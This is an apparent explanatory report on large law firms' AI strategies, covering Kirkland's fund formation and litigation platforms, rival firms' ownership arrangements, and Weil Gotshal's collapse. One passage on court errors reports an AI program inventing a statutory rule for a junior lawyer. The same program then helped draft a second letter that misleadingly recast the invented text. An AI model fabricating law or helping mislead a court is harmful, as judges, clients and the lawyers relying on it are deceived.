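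The demonstration is good evidence that Kirkland had a working system for turning comments and model documents into draft provisions. It provides little evidence of how often the drafts are right, because Kirkland chose the example and a company that helped build the product hosted the event. Berthou said that work that used to take a lawyer days "now happens in minutes", and Kirkland & Ellis' *5 Key Takeaways From Kirkland’s Fund Formation Engine* repeats the claim for drafting, analysis and synthesis. Neither gives the number of documents tested, the time lawyers spent on corrections or the share of drafts they threw away.

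A drafting time of minutes is believable, since commercial AI tools already draft that quickly, but clients care about how long the whole job takes. Suppose a response to one investor's comments used to take a lawyer 16 hours. If the engine drafts it in ten minutes and a lawyer spends five hours checking and correcting it, the job takes about a third as long as before. That would be a large saving, but much smaller than the claimed reduction from days to minutes.

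Kirkland also says that the engine is "unique in the market" and becomes smarter each time its lawyers use it. The claim of uniqueness is doubtful if it means that nobody else has a comparable tool. Fried Frank, another large firm, had introduced its own fund formation tool a week earlier. Artificial Lawyer's *SmartEsq Grows Funds Skills, Critiques Kirkland AI Move* (2026) excerpts an essay by Esther Chiang of SmartEsq, who also disputes that Kirkland's product is new. SmartEsq sells software for fund lawyers, so it competes with the engine. Kirkland's claim is easier to defend if it refers to the engine's contents, because no rival has Kirkland's files.

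"Smarter" could mean that the system saves each approved clause and correction to retrieve for later jobs, or that Kirkland uses the corrections to fine-tune a model. Saving examples is simpler and easier to undo than fine-tuning, but the examples must be chosen carefully, because a clause that an associate accepted in a hurry to close a deal should not become a precedent for the whole firm. Kirkland has not said which method it uses or who decides what the engine keeps.

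Berthou objected that off-the-shelf products rest on common market knowledge. The Global Legal Post reported that she also rejected them because they could not connect the many parts of a transaction, which is the problem an ontology addresses. She told the Financial Times that Kirkland spoke to many technology companies and picked Palantir for its data security, record and staff, while being "mindful" of news reports about it. US immigration authorities have used Palantir's software to help round up undocumented immigrants. She also said the engine had to protect client confidences and respect ethical walls, which keep lawyers on one matter from seeing another client's files.

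### Changing models and running them in-house

Kirkland's "model agnostic" design keeps the records and rules outside the language model. When a lawyer asks for a clause, the software collects the relevant facts and precedents and sends them with instructions to whichever model the firm has chosen. The model returns a draft, which the software stores.

Switching models still takes some work. Two models may respond differently to the same instructions, and a new one that writes better clauses may be worse at detecting that Hazel has two entities. A sensible firm would first test both models on a few hundred old tasks with known answers. Palantir's software includes a feature for comparing models on a customer's own tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's account of the launch. If Kirkland fine-tunes a model, it would have to repeat the training on each replacement, but it could reuse the examples.

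Bloomberg Law wrote that the design protects Kirkland from dependence on any single AI provider, including Palantir. That is true of the foundation model but much less clear for Palantir's software, which supplies the ontology that holds the links, rules and actions. Kirkland could presumably take its documents and data elsewhere, but it would have to rebuild much of the structure that makes them useful. The difficulty would depend on the contract and the format in which Kirkland can export its records, both of which are private.

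In June, Kirkland advertised for a director to manage chip clusters on its own premises, which strongly suggests that it plans to run some AI on its own equipment. The director would also manage Microsoft's cloud AI services, so some of the work would probably run in the cloud.

The advertisements do not show whether Kirkland had any such chips in June, how many it wanted, or whether the Fund Formation Engine would use them. They also do not show that Kirkland plans to train a foundation model. A modest cluster can run or fine-tune an existing open model, or convert millions of documents into a form that software can search. Artificial Lawyer expects Kirkland to fine-tune open models. The advertisements are consistent with that, but also with a cluster that only runs models without modifying them.

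### The Syllo agreement for litigation

In a large American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, sometimes millions of them. Lawyers search them for evidence, question witnesses, build a timeline of events and write arguments for the court. Syllo sells a single platform for this work. It can produce chronologies with links to the underlying evidence, track where a document has been used as an exhibit, and organize testimony, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Kirkland Partners With Syllo For Secret Sauce Litigation* (June 29, 2026).

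Kirkland selected Syllo's platform for its whole litigation practice after what it calls a multiyear evaluation of the market. In August, Ballard Spahr (2026), a firm with more than 400 litigators, announced that it was introducing the same platform throughout the firm. Because the platform is not exclusive to Kirkland, Kirkland's advantage has to come from what it adds to the platform.

Kirkland & Ellis says that it alone may build proprietary products "within and around" the platform, including "knowledge infrastructure" that connects to it. Kirkland might write a tool that compares a chronology from Syllo with how its trial partners ordered evidence in earlier price-fixing cases. Ballard Spahr could produce the chronology but would not have Kirkland's tool. This control is more limited than the full ownership Jon Ballis described, because Kirkland announced no right to own the underlying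 platform.

The exclusivity lasts for "an extended period", but Kirkland has not said how many years that is. If the period is two years, Kirkland might spend most of it building and testing before rivals get the same rights. Seven years would give it much longer to use what it built. When the period ends, Kirkland would not necessarily have to share its additions, but Syllo could let other firms build their own.

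Kirkland would also have to consider what happens if it stops using Syllo or if a competitor buys Syllo. A tool that runs inside Syllo's platform might stop working, but a separate database of Kirkland's trial strategies could probably connect to another product. The firm would therefore be wise to keep its most valuable knowledge outside the platform.

Syllo has published some measurements of one task, finding relevant documents. *Agentic AI Document Review Is Transformative for Complex Litigation* (Tai, Chivers and colleagues, 2025) describes Syllo's use in active lawsuits. According to LawSites' *How two litigators spent five years in stealth* (2026), the paper reports that, on average, Syllo found 97.8% of the relevant documents (recall) and 79.7% of the documents it selected were relevant (precision). If a collection contained 10,000 relevant documents, a system with those averages would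 miss 220 of them and select about 2,500 irrelevant ones, which lawyers would have to weed out.

These are strong results, and missing 2.2% of the documents is probably tolerable in most cases. However, all but one of the paper's technical contributors worked for Syllo, and the practitioners who contributed came from law firms, including Ballard Spahr. The figures are estimates, since nobody knows exactly how many relevant documents a large collection holds. A missed document matters more if it is the email that decides the case, and we can't tell from an average how often that happens.

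LawSites also reports that a team at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, hired only weeks before a merger trial, used Syllo on more than 70,000 documents and won. This shows that lawyers trusted the software in a serious case, but the win could have had many other causes.

### What two court errors show about checking

High recall does not prevent a lawyer from citing a case that does not exist. Two errors in spring 2026, both at prominent firms with written AI policies, show what can go wrong between research and filing.

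Sullivan & Cromwell represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings in a New York bankruptcy court. On April 9 it filed an emergency motion that contained false AI output. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors and told Sullivan & Cromwell. Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to the judge in a letter on April 18, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), and listed corrections to case numbers, dates, page references and quotations in 21 paragraphs and footnotes of the motion. References to one case, *In re BYJU's Alpha*, needed correction in four paragraphs.

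The firm already had rules against this. Before its lawyers could use generative AI, they had to complete two training modules in which they were told to "trust nothing and verify everything". Someone ignored the policy, and the firm's separate review of citations also missed the errors. Some of the mistakes appear to have been human, but it is unclear from the letter which ones. A later check of the firm's other filings in the case found more small errors, which were not attributed to AI. A tool that compared every citation with its source would have been useful for both AI and human errors.

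The record is fuller in the English case because the court obtained 59 pages of a junior lawyer's exchanges with an AI program. Judge Mullen's judgment, *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith* (Mullen, 2026), follows them almost hour by hour. Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, had asked the court to move several insolvency cases from one professional to another. Mullen asked what power he had to release the outgoing liquidator from liability. The junior lawyer put the question to the AI program, which the firm was testing, and it invented a rule that gave the judge this power. Mullen discovered the error; the real rule with that number deals with who may make an application.

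The program's answers repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website. On March 30 a partner read the draft letter and called it "good to go" without looking up the rule. A senior associate gave it only a quick look, since the partner had already approved it. Neither knew that AI had been involved. The junior lawyer then asked the program about the wording again, and its answer at 2:42 p.m. included advice to check the source before quoting it. The letter went to the court nine minutes later. The lawyer had taken out the quotation marks but left the invented text in italics after the words "which provides as follows".

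Judge Mullen looked up the rule, found nothing like the quoted text in it, and asked for an explanation. The junior lawyer then pasted the full text of the real rule into the program, which correctly responded that the quoted wording did not exist. But the lawyer kept asking for changes to the reply and, with the program's help, wrote a second letter that presented the invented text as a summary of several provisions. The judge found that letter misleading too. He publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors and left the investigation to the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had already reported itself. He decided not to pursue contempt proceedings and stressed that he was making no final findings of fact.

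The first letter might never have gone out if the program had retrieved the rule from an official source instead of generating it without looking it up. Retrieval did not prevent the second letter, because the program had the correct text by then and the remaining problem was a false account of how the lawyers had worked. The software had suggested that the lawyers make sure the account was accurate.

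A good litigation tool could also have made the warnings harder to ignore. They stayed in the junior lawyer's chat, where neither supervisor saw them. Software could mark each unverified quotation in the draft until a named lawyer had opened the source. It could also prevent a passage from being formatted as a quotation unless the words matched the source. Kirkland's announcement of the Syllo agreement does not describe how the platform checks legal citations. The links in Syllo's chronologies lead to evidence in the case, which helps lawyers check facts but not the content of statutes or earlier judgments.

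Software can confirm that a case exists, that a quotation is exact and that it appears on the cited page, but a lawyer still has to read enough of the judgment to see whether it supports the argument, and check whether a later court has rejected it. Mullen quotes a 2025 English ruling that puts this duty both on lawyers who use AI for research and on those who rely on a colleague's AI research. A partner therefore cannot assume that an associate has checked the sources.

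At ten minutes per source, checking a motion with 40 citations takes nearly seven hours. Software that opens each source at the right page could cut that time considerably, but a firm in a hurry will be tempted to skip the remaining reading, and the Sullivan & Cromwell filing was an emergency motion.

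## How other firms have arranged ownership of their AI

Kirkland keeps its Fund Formation Engine to itself. At least three of its rivals, A&O Shearman, Latham & Watkins and Fried Frank, have also worked on AI tools for fund lawyers, but on different terms. Some firms let a technology company sell the tools they helped build, others keep theirs for their own use, and many buy existing products.

### A&O Shearman sells its tools

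A&O Shearman was Harvey's first customer. In 2023 the firm developed a contract tool called ContractMatrix with Harvey and Microsoft, according to Chronicle.lu's *A&O Shearman Announces €1bn AI Investment* (2026). It sells ContractMatrix to clients and other organizations, partly through Microsoft's online marketplaces, according to Microsoft's *How A&O Shearman is reshaping law with trailblazing AI tool*.

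A&O Shearman later worked with Harvey on AI agents for antitrust filings, cybersecurity, fund formation and loan review. The firm announced that it would use the agents and sell them to clients and other law firms. Customers pay a subscription or a fee for each use, and A&O Shearman takes a share of the revenue. A bank could review loans with software shaped by the firm's finance lawyers without hiring those lawyers every time. The firm would lose some fees, but it would earn revenue that doesn't depend on the hours its lawyers work.

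Each practice at A&O Shearman will spend 3% of its time building specialist tools for its own area of law, and that time makes up most of the firm's new $1.1 billion program, according to Peacock (2026) in *A&O Shearman announces new AI strategy, valued at $1.1bn over five years*. The commitment looks more modest in hours. If 50 lawyers in a practice each bill 1,800 hours a year, 3% of their time is 2,700 hours, or one and a half full-time lawyers. The cost also depends on how busy they are. LawFuel valued the time as a share of the firm's revenue, which is correct if clients would otherwise have paid for every hour. In a quiet month the firm pays its associates' salaries anyway, so their time on software costs it very little.

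A&O Shearman says it has learned over four years that specialist tools with built-in legal expertise are worth more to clients than general ones. In September 2026, 96% of partners and 93% of lawyers used the firm's AI tools, and they completed more than 558,000 "activities" in ContractMatrix and Harvey, or about 25,000 each working day. An activity might be a single question or the review of a whole contract, so the total indicates that use is routine but doesn't measure how much work lawyers do with the tools. The firm also reported that demand for its ContractMatrix services had grown ninefold in a year, which is hard to judge without a starting figure.

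David Wakeling, A&O Shearman's global head of AI, said the firm designs each AI system with the client and wants earlier conversations about how "the economics can evolve" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *A&O Shearman lawyers ordered to sacrifice billable hours to build AI tools*). The firm does not appear to have said whether it will sell tools from the new program to other law firms. It already offers them some of its existing tools, so it seems unlikely to keep all the new ones private.

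### Freshfields builds with Anthropic

Freshfields partnered directly with Anthropic, a developer of foundation models. Freshfields (2026) announced in April that it had given 5,700 employees access to Anthropic's Claude models through its own AI platform and would use Anthropic's products in all 33 offices. The two companies are also developing legal tools together. Freshfields' staff and Anthropic's legal team will use them, and other law firms may later be able to buy them, according to the Global Legal Post's *Freshfields seeks to ‘co-innovate at pace’ with Anthropic partnership*.

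Freshfields is helping to make a product for its competitors. The main benefits to the firm are that its lawyers can use the tools during development, before rivals can buy them, and can push for features that suit the firm's own work. Dentons, another large firm, made a similar deal with OpenAI at the end of 2025. Saunders writes that Dentons gets early access to OpenAI's latest models and technical help in building its own tools.

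Freshfields also does legal work for Anthropic. The firm and Anthropic's in-house lawyers planned to develop new ways of using AI in that work over the year after the announcement. This gives Freshfields a client that is more willing than most to have unfinished software tested on its legal work.

A head start helps a firm most if the firm uses it to win clients or change how its lawyers work, because those gains can last after early access ends. If Freshfields' lawyers only draft a little faster for a year, the advantage will disappear when other firms get the same tools. The early evidence covers only use of the tools. Freshfields reported that use of Claude rose by about 500% in the first six weeks, but use of almost any new product grows quickly at first.

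Freshfields uses more than one AI supplier. When it announced the Anthropic agreement, more than 5,000 of its employees were already using AI tools built with Google's technology. It is unclear how Freshfields and Anthropic divide development costs, or whether Freshfields would receive anything from sales to rivals.

### Latham builds with Harvey

On October 27, 2026, almost five months after Kirkland introduced its engine, Latham & Watkins (2026) announced that it would develop fund formation software with Harvey. *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* (Lewallen, 2026) reports that Latham's lawyers will work with Harvey's engineers on the product, which Latham and Harvey might later market to other firms. Rene Mendoza, Latham's chief information officer, told Lewallen that it would be "a separate product within the Harvey suite" and would combine AI agents with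 project management, document analysis and automation of routine steps.

A product within Harvey's suite will most likely belong to Harvey, with Latham contributing its lawyers' knowledge of how funds are formed. It is unclear whether Latham would share the revenue or have exclusive use of the product for a time. With two years of exclusive use, Latham would be in a position close to Kirkland's at a much lower cost, but if Harvey released the product to other firms immediately, Latham would have little more than a tool that suits its habits.

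Latham & Watkins had already licensed Harvey's software for the whole firm in 2025. It also acts as Harvey's lawyer, and advised the company on its latest funding round in September 2026 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Latham therefore earns fees from the company it pays for software, and has some reason to want Harvey to grow even if the new product helps other fund lawyers catch up.

Harvey had also previously worked on fund formation with A&O Shearman. Even if a contract keeps one firm's documents out of the other's product, Harvey's engineers will still remember which features fund lawyers found useful, so Harvey can learn from both firms. Each firm knows only about its own work with Harvey.

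### Fried Frank and Simmons & Simmons build for themselves

Fried Frank's fund tool, FundAssist, is closer to Kirkland's because the firm developed it for its own lawyers and clients. Bloomberg Law attributes the tool to the firm's long history of well-structured data. Data is well structured when records follow a consistent form. If every side letter in an archive names the fund and investor, gives the date and labels each clause, software can easily find the last five fee discounts a particular manager agreed to. If the letters are instead saved under names such as "final v3", someone has to sort them first.

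FundAssist runs on OpenAI's models in a private cloud, isolated to protect client confidences, according to Private Equity Wire's *Fried Frank develops AI platform to accelerate PE fund formation work*. It searches Fried Frank's past deals for suitable clauses and for the wording each client prefers. Separate agents handle small jobs, such as updating party names, correcting grammar and assessing how another jurisdiction's law affects a document.

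Fund managers who hire Fried Frank can use part of the system themselves to ask questions across their own fund documents in a secure environment. The firm can also adjust a library of precedent documents for each client, according to the Global Legal Post's *Fried Frank launches proprietary AI platform to support firm’s fund work*. A manager with three funds might ask which investors must approve a change of strategy, and get an answer without paying for an associate's time. The firm gives up a small fee, but a manager whose documents are all searchable in its system has a reason to use the firm for the next fund.

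Kenneth Rosh, Fried Frank's chairman, said FundAssist was producing "significant cost savings" but gave no figure. At the launch, the firm was still testing the part that writes first drafts of long fund documents, which would probably save the most.

Fried Frank buys most of its other AI tools. It uses Legora to review and draft documents, Draftwise for contracts, Centari to analyze deals, and ProVision for side letters. The firm seems to build tools only where its own records give it an advantage. This costs less than Kirkland's single platform for all its lawyers, but Fried Frank's lawyers have to move between several programs.

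Simmons & Simmons went further toward independence. Saunders reports that the firm built its Percy platform entirely in-house, using its own language-model specialists, and launched it in late 2023. Percy runs inside the firm's network on what Saunders calls a purpose-built "legal inference engine". Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer, so the phrase probably describes software that controls how models handle legal questions. It does not mean that the firm trained a foundation model.

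Allen & Gledhill, a Singapore firm, similarly runs its AI platform on its own premises because its financial services clients have strict confidentiality requirements. A bank that forbids its lawyers to send documents to an outside AI company may still hire a firm whose system keeps them on the premises. Control over where documents go can matter more to such a firm than having better software than its rivals.

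Simmons & Simmons started building Percy when there were few legal AI products to buy. Its team now has to keep Percy competitive with products from well-funded specialists. If Percy falls behind, the firm could switch to one of those products and keep its organized files and its lawyers' experience with AI, but much of the Percy software would be worthless.

### Polsinelli's case for buying

Polsinelli's chief operating officer, Regan Lemke, told Bloomberg Law that the firm adapts the AI products it buys but is not trying to compete with big technology companies. Harvey's revenue allows a rough estimate of how much a firm can save by buying. Harvey earns more than $400 million a year from more than 3,000 customers, or about $133,000 each. Large law firms pay far more than that, but even a firm that paid ten times the average would spend only $1.3 million a year, just over 1% of what Kirkland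 planned to spend in 2026. It could also leave when its contract ended, while a firm that builds its own system cannot get its money back.

Buying also makes sense if legal AI improves mainly because foundation models improve, since a vendor's customers get most of that benefit too. They can still use their institutional knowledge by connecting their own files through retrieval, but they rely on the vendor's idea of how a lawyer should use that knowledge.

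### The arrangements compared

Kirkland does not plan to sell its platform to other firms, according to City AM's *Elite law firm to splash £370m on building own AI tool*. The table compares this arrangement with those of other firms. Kirkland's row leaves out its litigation tools because Syllo can sell the underlying software to anyone.

| Firm | Who pays for development | Who owns the result | Who may sell it | What the firm gets |
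|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkland | Kirkland | Kirkland, or it has a right to own it | Kirkland, which does not plan to sell to other firms | Exclusive use |
| A&O Shearman | Mostly the firm, in lawyers' time; Harvey and Microsoft worked on some tools | Unclear for the tools built with Harvey and Microsoft | A&O Shearman sells ContractMatrix; clients and other firms can buy the Harvey agents | Its own use and a share of the agents' revenue |
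| Freshfields | Freshfields and Anthropic, in unknown shares | Unclear | Anthropic | Early use, influence over the design and work for Anthropic |
| Latham | Latham and Harvey, in unknown shares | Probably Harvey | Probably Harvey | A fund tool shaped by its own lawyers |
| Fried Frank | Fried Frank | Fried Frank, apart from OpenAI's models | Fried Frank, if it chooses | A tool for its own lawyers and fund clients |
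| Simmons & Simmons | Simmons & Simmons | Simmons & Simmons | Simmons & Simmons, if it chooses | Control of the system and the documents in it |
| Polsinelli | The vendors, who recover the cost from all their customers | The vendors, apart from Polsinelli's additions | The vendors | Low cost and freedom to switch |

### Selling to rivals or paying for everything

A firm that sells its tools helps its competitors. If 20 law firms each paid A&O Shearman $250,000 a year to use its fund formation agent, the $5 million total would be about 0.14% of A&O Shearman's annual revenue. If the agent helped those firms win even a few large funds that would otherwise have hired A&O Shearman, the lost fees could easily exceed that income.

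But refusing to sell protects a firm only if its rivals can't get something similar elsewhere. In fund formation they increasingly can, from SmartEsq and perhaps soon from Harvey and Latham. A&O Shearman therefore gives up less by selling than it might seem to, but for the same reason it probably can't charge much.

A&O Shearman can also choose what to leave out of the products it sells. A tool that compares a side letter with common market terms is reasonably safe to sell, since other firms could build one. Records of which investors drop which demands, and how late in the negotiation, are more valuable and harder for a rival to copy, so the firm would do better to keep those. Other law firms may not want to put their clients' documents into a competitor's product, which is a good reason to sell through Harvey or Microsoft.

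A firm that keeps its software to itself avoids helping its rivals but bears the full cost. If the software costs $20 million a year to develop and maintain, a firm with 1,000 lawyers pays $20,000 per lawyer. A vendor that sells the same software to 100 firms of that size can cover the cost by charging $200 per lawyer. To justify owning its version, the firm would have to gain at least $19,800 more per lawyer each year through extra work, higher fees or lower costs.

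Kirkland could find $500 million more easily than most firms. For a smaller firm, Fried Frank's approach of building one tool for one strong practice looks much more sensible than building everything.

### Whether vendors will compete with law firms

Dom Conte told Bloomberg Law that a firm that buys its AI off the shelf is "building the competitor of the future". His company would gain if firms chose custom tools, but his warning has some merit, because a vendor may learn from a firm how to take its clients. Harvey and Legora declined to comment.

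Harvey already sells to both law firms and their clients. Its customers include 80% of the hundred highest-ranked US law firms and half of the Fortune 10, the ten largest US companies by revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (2026). In July 2026 it bought Benchmark, a New York company whose software helps asset managers record what they know from past investments and use it on new deals. Latham & Watkins (2026) advised Harvey on that purchase too. Asset managers hire fund lawyers at Kirkland and Latham. If Harvey sells them both Benchmark's software and a fund formation tool, their in-house lawyers could answer many investor comments themselves and call an outside firm only for the difficult ones.

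Harvey could not easily become a law firm in most of the United States, because nonlawyers generally may not own one. The more likely danger to law firms is that clients will use Harvey's software to do more of their own legal work, and the firms will lose those fees.

How much a firm adds to this danger depends on what it shows the vendor. Polsinelli mostly uses standard products, and a vendor can learn from such a customer which features lawyers use and where they get stuck, even if the contract prevents it from training models on the firm's documents. Latham will reveal far more, because its lawyers will sit with Harvey's engineers and explain how they form a fund. By Conte's reasoning, firms that help vendors build products should worry more than firms that only buy them, though the firms that help can at least bargain for something in return.

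So many of the largest US firms already use Harvey that another firm's refusal would barely slow the company's learning. Law firms as a group might have been better off teaching vendors less, but each firm that held back would have gone without useful software while its rivals taught the vendors anyway.

Harvey also has reason not to pursue law firms' clients too openly, because the firms are still among its most important customers and could move to Legora or to general assistants such as Claude. When it raised money in September, Harvey had recently introduced its first post-trained open-weight model, a model with published parameters that a company has trained further for its own purposes. Latham & Watkins' account of the funding describes Harvey's aim as helping law firms and in-house teams to "build and own their intelligence". A firm that takes up the offer should ask whether it could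 take a model trained on its work to another vendor, because otherwise its ownership would mean little in practice.

Kirkland's platform only partly protects the firm. Kirkland avoids showing Harvey how its best fund lawyers work by building its own tools, but its private equity clients can still buy Harvey's software, including whatever Latham's lawyers teach it to do.

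## Why Weil Gotshal closed and what its AI was worth

A law firm that owns its AI still depends on lawyers who are free to leave. On August 25, 2026, Weil, Gotshal & Manges announced a new AI tool for litigation and an agreement with Google Cloud. Nine weeks later, after dozens of partners had left, Weil's leaders recommended closing the firm.

### A profitable firm with richer rivals

Weil opened in 1931 and became best known for bankruptcy work, including the Enron and Lehman Brothers cases (Betz, 2026, *Wall Street law firm that handled Enron, Lehman Brothers bankruptcies*). In 2025 it had revenue of $2.078 billion, the 29th-highest of any US law firm, and an average profit of $5.593 million per equity partner, the 20th-highest. It employed almost 1,200 lawyers and about 1,000 other people. *5 Takeaways From Weil Gotshal’s Collapse* (Lat, 2026) gives these figures and argues that Weil's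 partners were doing well but the firm was weak relative to its competitors, whose profits had grown much faster.

Kirkland's average profit per equity partner was about twice Weil's, so it could offer a successful Weil partner a large raise and still gain from the hire. The most sought-after partners, rainmakers who bring in a large share of a firm's client work, can command more than $20 million, according to LawFuel's *The Original Boomerang Boomerangs Out* (2026).

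### From the succession plan to the vote

Barry Wolf had led Weil for 16 years and would reach the firm's mandatory retirement age at the end of 2027. On March 17, 2026, Weil (2026) announced that Ramona Nee, who co-headed its US private equity practice, would succeed him as executive partner on January 1, 2027. Jonathon Soler, a fund lawyer, would run the firm's operations as managing partner, and Michael Aiello, who handled mergers, would chair a new committee on strategy and growth. All three have since chosen other firms.

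Partners began to leave in the spring. In August, Nee told a handful of the firm's leaders that she did not want the job, according to LawFuel's *Weil Gotshal Wind-Down* (2026). The Google announcement on August 25 still called her the incoming executive partner. Over the next few weeks, several more partners, including a co-head of private equity and a co-head of private funds, left Weil, mostly for Simpson Thacher and Paul Weiss.

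News of Aiello's resignation came on Friday, September 11. He chaired the 600-lawyer corporate department, about half the firm, and was Weil's biggest and highest-paid rainmaker. In June he had advised Fox on its $22 billion purchase of Roku, and in July he had led the team advising MarketAxess, a bond-trading company, on its $6 billion sale. Cravath, Swaine & Moore, another Wall Street firm, announced that it was hiring him and five other Weil merger partners, apparently its largest group hire ever, according to Law360's *Cravath Makes Historic Group Hire In Weil M&A Addition*. They started on November 6, according to an unnamed source in Law360's *Weil's Corporate Leader, Team Join Cravath*.

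Even then, few people expected Weil to close. A law student who was due to start there in 2027 asked Lat how worried he should be, and Lat told him not to worry. That was reasonable, because Weil had recovered from the loss of several prominent partners in 2013 and 2014, and firms such as K&L Gates and O'Melveny & Myers had survived similar scares.

This time the departures sped up. Weil held merger talks with another New York firm, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, but they failed. On October 28 the management committee recommended an "orderly wind-down", and Wolf told lawyers and staff in a series of video calls. The firm told associates and staff they would get 90 days of salary and benefits, according to a Bloomberg Law source cited in EconoTimes' *Weil Partners Face Vote on Proposed Wind-Down After Failed Merger Talks* (2026). On November 10, 97% of the partners who voted chose to dissolve the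 firm.

By then, nearly 50 partners had left in 2026, taking at least $500 million of business with them, according to Law.com's sources, cited in *Weil Gotshal partners vote to dissolve firm* (Li, 2026). That would be about 24% of the firm's 2025 revenue. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how much work will follow a partner until the clients decide.

### How departures feed on each other

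A large law firm is more likely than most companies to lose clients when a few senior people leave, because many clients think of a particular partner as their lawyer and will follow that partner to a new firm. The old firm can do little to prevent this, since the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.6, which each state adopts in its own version, restricts contracts that would stop lawyers from practicing after they leave.

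When a partner leaves, the old firm still has to pay its fixed costs. In a hypothetical firm with 100 equal partners, each partner brings in $10 million a year and has a team of associates that costs $4 million and leaves with the partner. Rent, support staff and other fixed costs total $200 million, regardless of the number of partners.

| Partners | Revenue | Cost of teams | Fixed costs | Profit per partner |
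|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 million | $400 million | $200 million | $4.0 million |
| 80 | $800 million | $320 million | $200 million | $3.5 million |
| 60 | $600 million | $240 million | $200 million | $2.7 million |
| 40 | $400 million | $160 million | $200 million | $1.0 million |

A partner who makes $4 million has no financial reason to accept a rival's offer of $3.8 million. But if 20 colleagues leave, each remaining partner loses $500,000 a year, and the same offer becomes a raise. The third 20 departures cost each remaining partner nearly $1.7 million a year. With only 33 partners left, the firm would lose money.

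A real firm can cut some fixed costs, but it usually cannot get out of a lease quickly. It also stops paying a rainmaker who leaves, so the other partners lose only what that person brought in beyond the cost of his or her pay and team. Aiello was the highest-paid person at Weil, so the direct loss may have been smaller than his deals suggest. His departure probably did more harm as a signal to everyone else.

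Partners who expect others to leave do better to go early, even before profits fall, while rivals still have places and the firm can still repay the money they invested in it. Similarly, in a bank run, depositors who think the bank is sound may still withdraw their money because they fear others will. Vladeck and two guests, one of them a legal recruiter, make this comparison in *A Run on the Bank* (Vladeck, 2026), a podcast episode about Weil.

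Ownership gives partners little reason to stay at a struggling firm. Stephen Phillips, a former partner at two global firms, explains in *Weil Gotshal collapse exposes the fragility of law firm partnerships* (Phillips, 2026) that departing equity partners get back exactly what they paid in. A partner who stays through a bad year therefore earns less and isn't compensated for it later.

### What set off the run at Weil

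Weil's public statement on October 28 gave no reason for the recommendation beyond "a careful review of strategic alternatives". Sources in Law360's *'Leadership Vacuum' Preceded Weil's Collapse* blamed leadership failures and strategic mistakes, while Lat and Phillips emphasize the profit gap with rivals. These explanations fit together, because higher pay elsewhere gave partners a reason to leave and the failed succession made it harder to persuade them that the firm would recover. Some had also been considering a move for a long time. Gibson Dunn had reportedly been talking to Weil's London fund lawyers for more than a year.

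No published evidence shows that AI caused the collapse. *Weil Gotshal is a canary in the legal coal mine* (Hausberg, 2026) comes closest of the commentary to blaming AI. It says that AI and the retirement of a generation of leaders are straining law firms in general, but it offers no evidence that Weil lost clients or partners because of AI. Hausberg also has a commercial interest. He argues that law firms need outside capital to pay for AI, and he runs a firm that invests in companies providing technology and other nonlegal services to law firms.

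Weil doesn't seem to have been short of capital. It was profitable and debt-free, according to LawFuel's *Weil Gotshal and the End of the Partnership Promise* (2026), and it was already paying for AI. Outside investment might have helped if it had given partners a stake that grew in value while they stayed, but that would have addressed the problem Phillips describes rather than a lack of technology.

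### A wind-down without a bankruptcy filing

Weil had not filed for bankruptcy by late November 2026, as far as public reports show. On November 13 it announced a "Plan of Liquidation", which its partners approved without a court. The plan is easy to mistake for a bankruptcy because the term also appears in bankruptcy cases, Weil was famous for bankruptcy work, and it hired restructuring officers as a bankrupt company would.

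A three-person committee now controls the firm. Its members are general counsel Robert Carangelo, tax partner Paul Wessel, and independent director Patricia Ferrari. Two restructuring officers and the law firm Davis Polk assist them, and Wolf will stay on as a consultant until at least the end of the year. The committee has to collect clients' debts to the firm and pay its creditors, mainly landlords.

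The unpaid bills are probably worth far more than any software. If Weil's clients took three months to pay on average, they would owe about $520 million at 2025 revenue. Collecting that money is harder for a closing firm because clients no longer need to stay on good terms with it, and the partners who know Weil's clients best now work elsewhere or soon will.

Outside bankruptcy court, the committee can sell assets without a judge's approval and avoid much of the expense of a bankruptcy case, but it has less protection from creditors. A bankruptcy filing automatically stops most creditors from suing or seizing assets. Without one, a landlord who dislikes the committee's offer can go to court. Experts interviewed for Law360's *Lessons From The Past For Weil's Final Curtain Call* thought Weil's leaders might have every reason to avoid bankruptcy court, but warned that closing such a firm takes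 more than an informal agreement among partners. If enough creditors refuse to cooperate, Weil could still end up in bankruptcy. That happened in 2012 to Dewey & LeBoeuf, another large New York firm, which had debts and other financial obligations when its lawyers left.

Weil's wind-down could take years. Stroock, another New York firm, completed its own in January 2026 after what one person involved called "only 26 months", according to Above the Law's *The End Of An Era* (2026). He attributed part of what creditors recovered to former partners' help in collecting unpaid bills. At the same pace, Weil would finish in January 2029.

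### Where the lawyers went

Rival firms mostly hired whole groups. The table shows the largest confirmed moves, mainly from LawFuel's *Weil Gotshal Diaspora Tracker* (2026) as of November 27.

| New firm | Group | Lawyers | Partners | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson Dunn | Soler's private funds group in New York, Washington and London | More than 120 | 23 | Joins January 1, 2027 |
| Milbank | The entire Paris office | 87 | 22 | Announced November 19 |
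| Kirkland | Nee's private equity and debt finance group | 40 | 6 | Joins January 2027 |
| Skadden | Restructuring lawyers led by Matt Barr | About 40 | 11 | Announced November 19 |
| Cravath | Aiello and five other merger partners | 6 | 6 | Joined November 6 |

These moves and those of a few individual partners account for about 300 lawyers, or a quarter of the firm. Sidley Austin was reportedly in talks to take on another 200 lawyers and staff. Many other lawyers may have found jobs without an announcement. Recruiters said in Law360's *Weil's 1,000 Staff Face 'Absorption' Issue In Hunt For Roles* that the roughly 1,000 non-lawyer staff face a harder search.

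Kirkland announced on November 6 that it was hiring Nee's group, and it has also hired Jeff White, a Weil antitrust partner. Forty lawyers add only about 1% to Kirkland's headcount, but they would bring in about $69 million a year in fees at Weil's average revenue per lawyer, or about $102 million at Kirkland's. The higher figure is roughly what Kirkland planned to spend on its AI platform in 2026. Much of the fee revenue would go to paying the lawyers.

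Lawyers who move as a group also take their experience with them. Soler's fund lawyers know which investors insist on which terms, and they will still know this at Gibson Dunn even if every document stays behind. Kirkland gets Nee's experience of private equity deals without buying Weil's archive.

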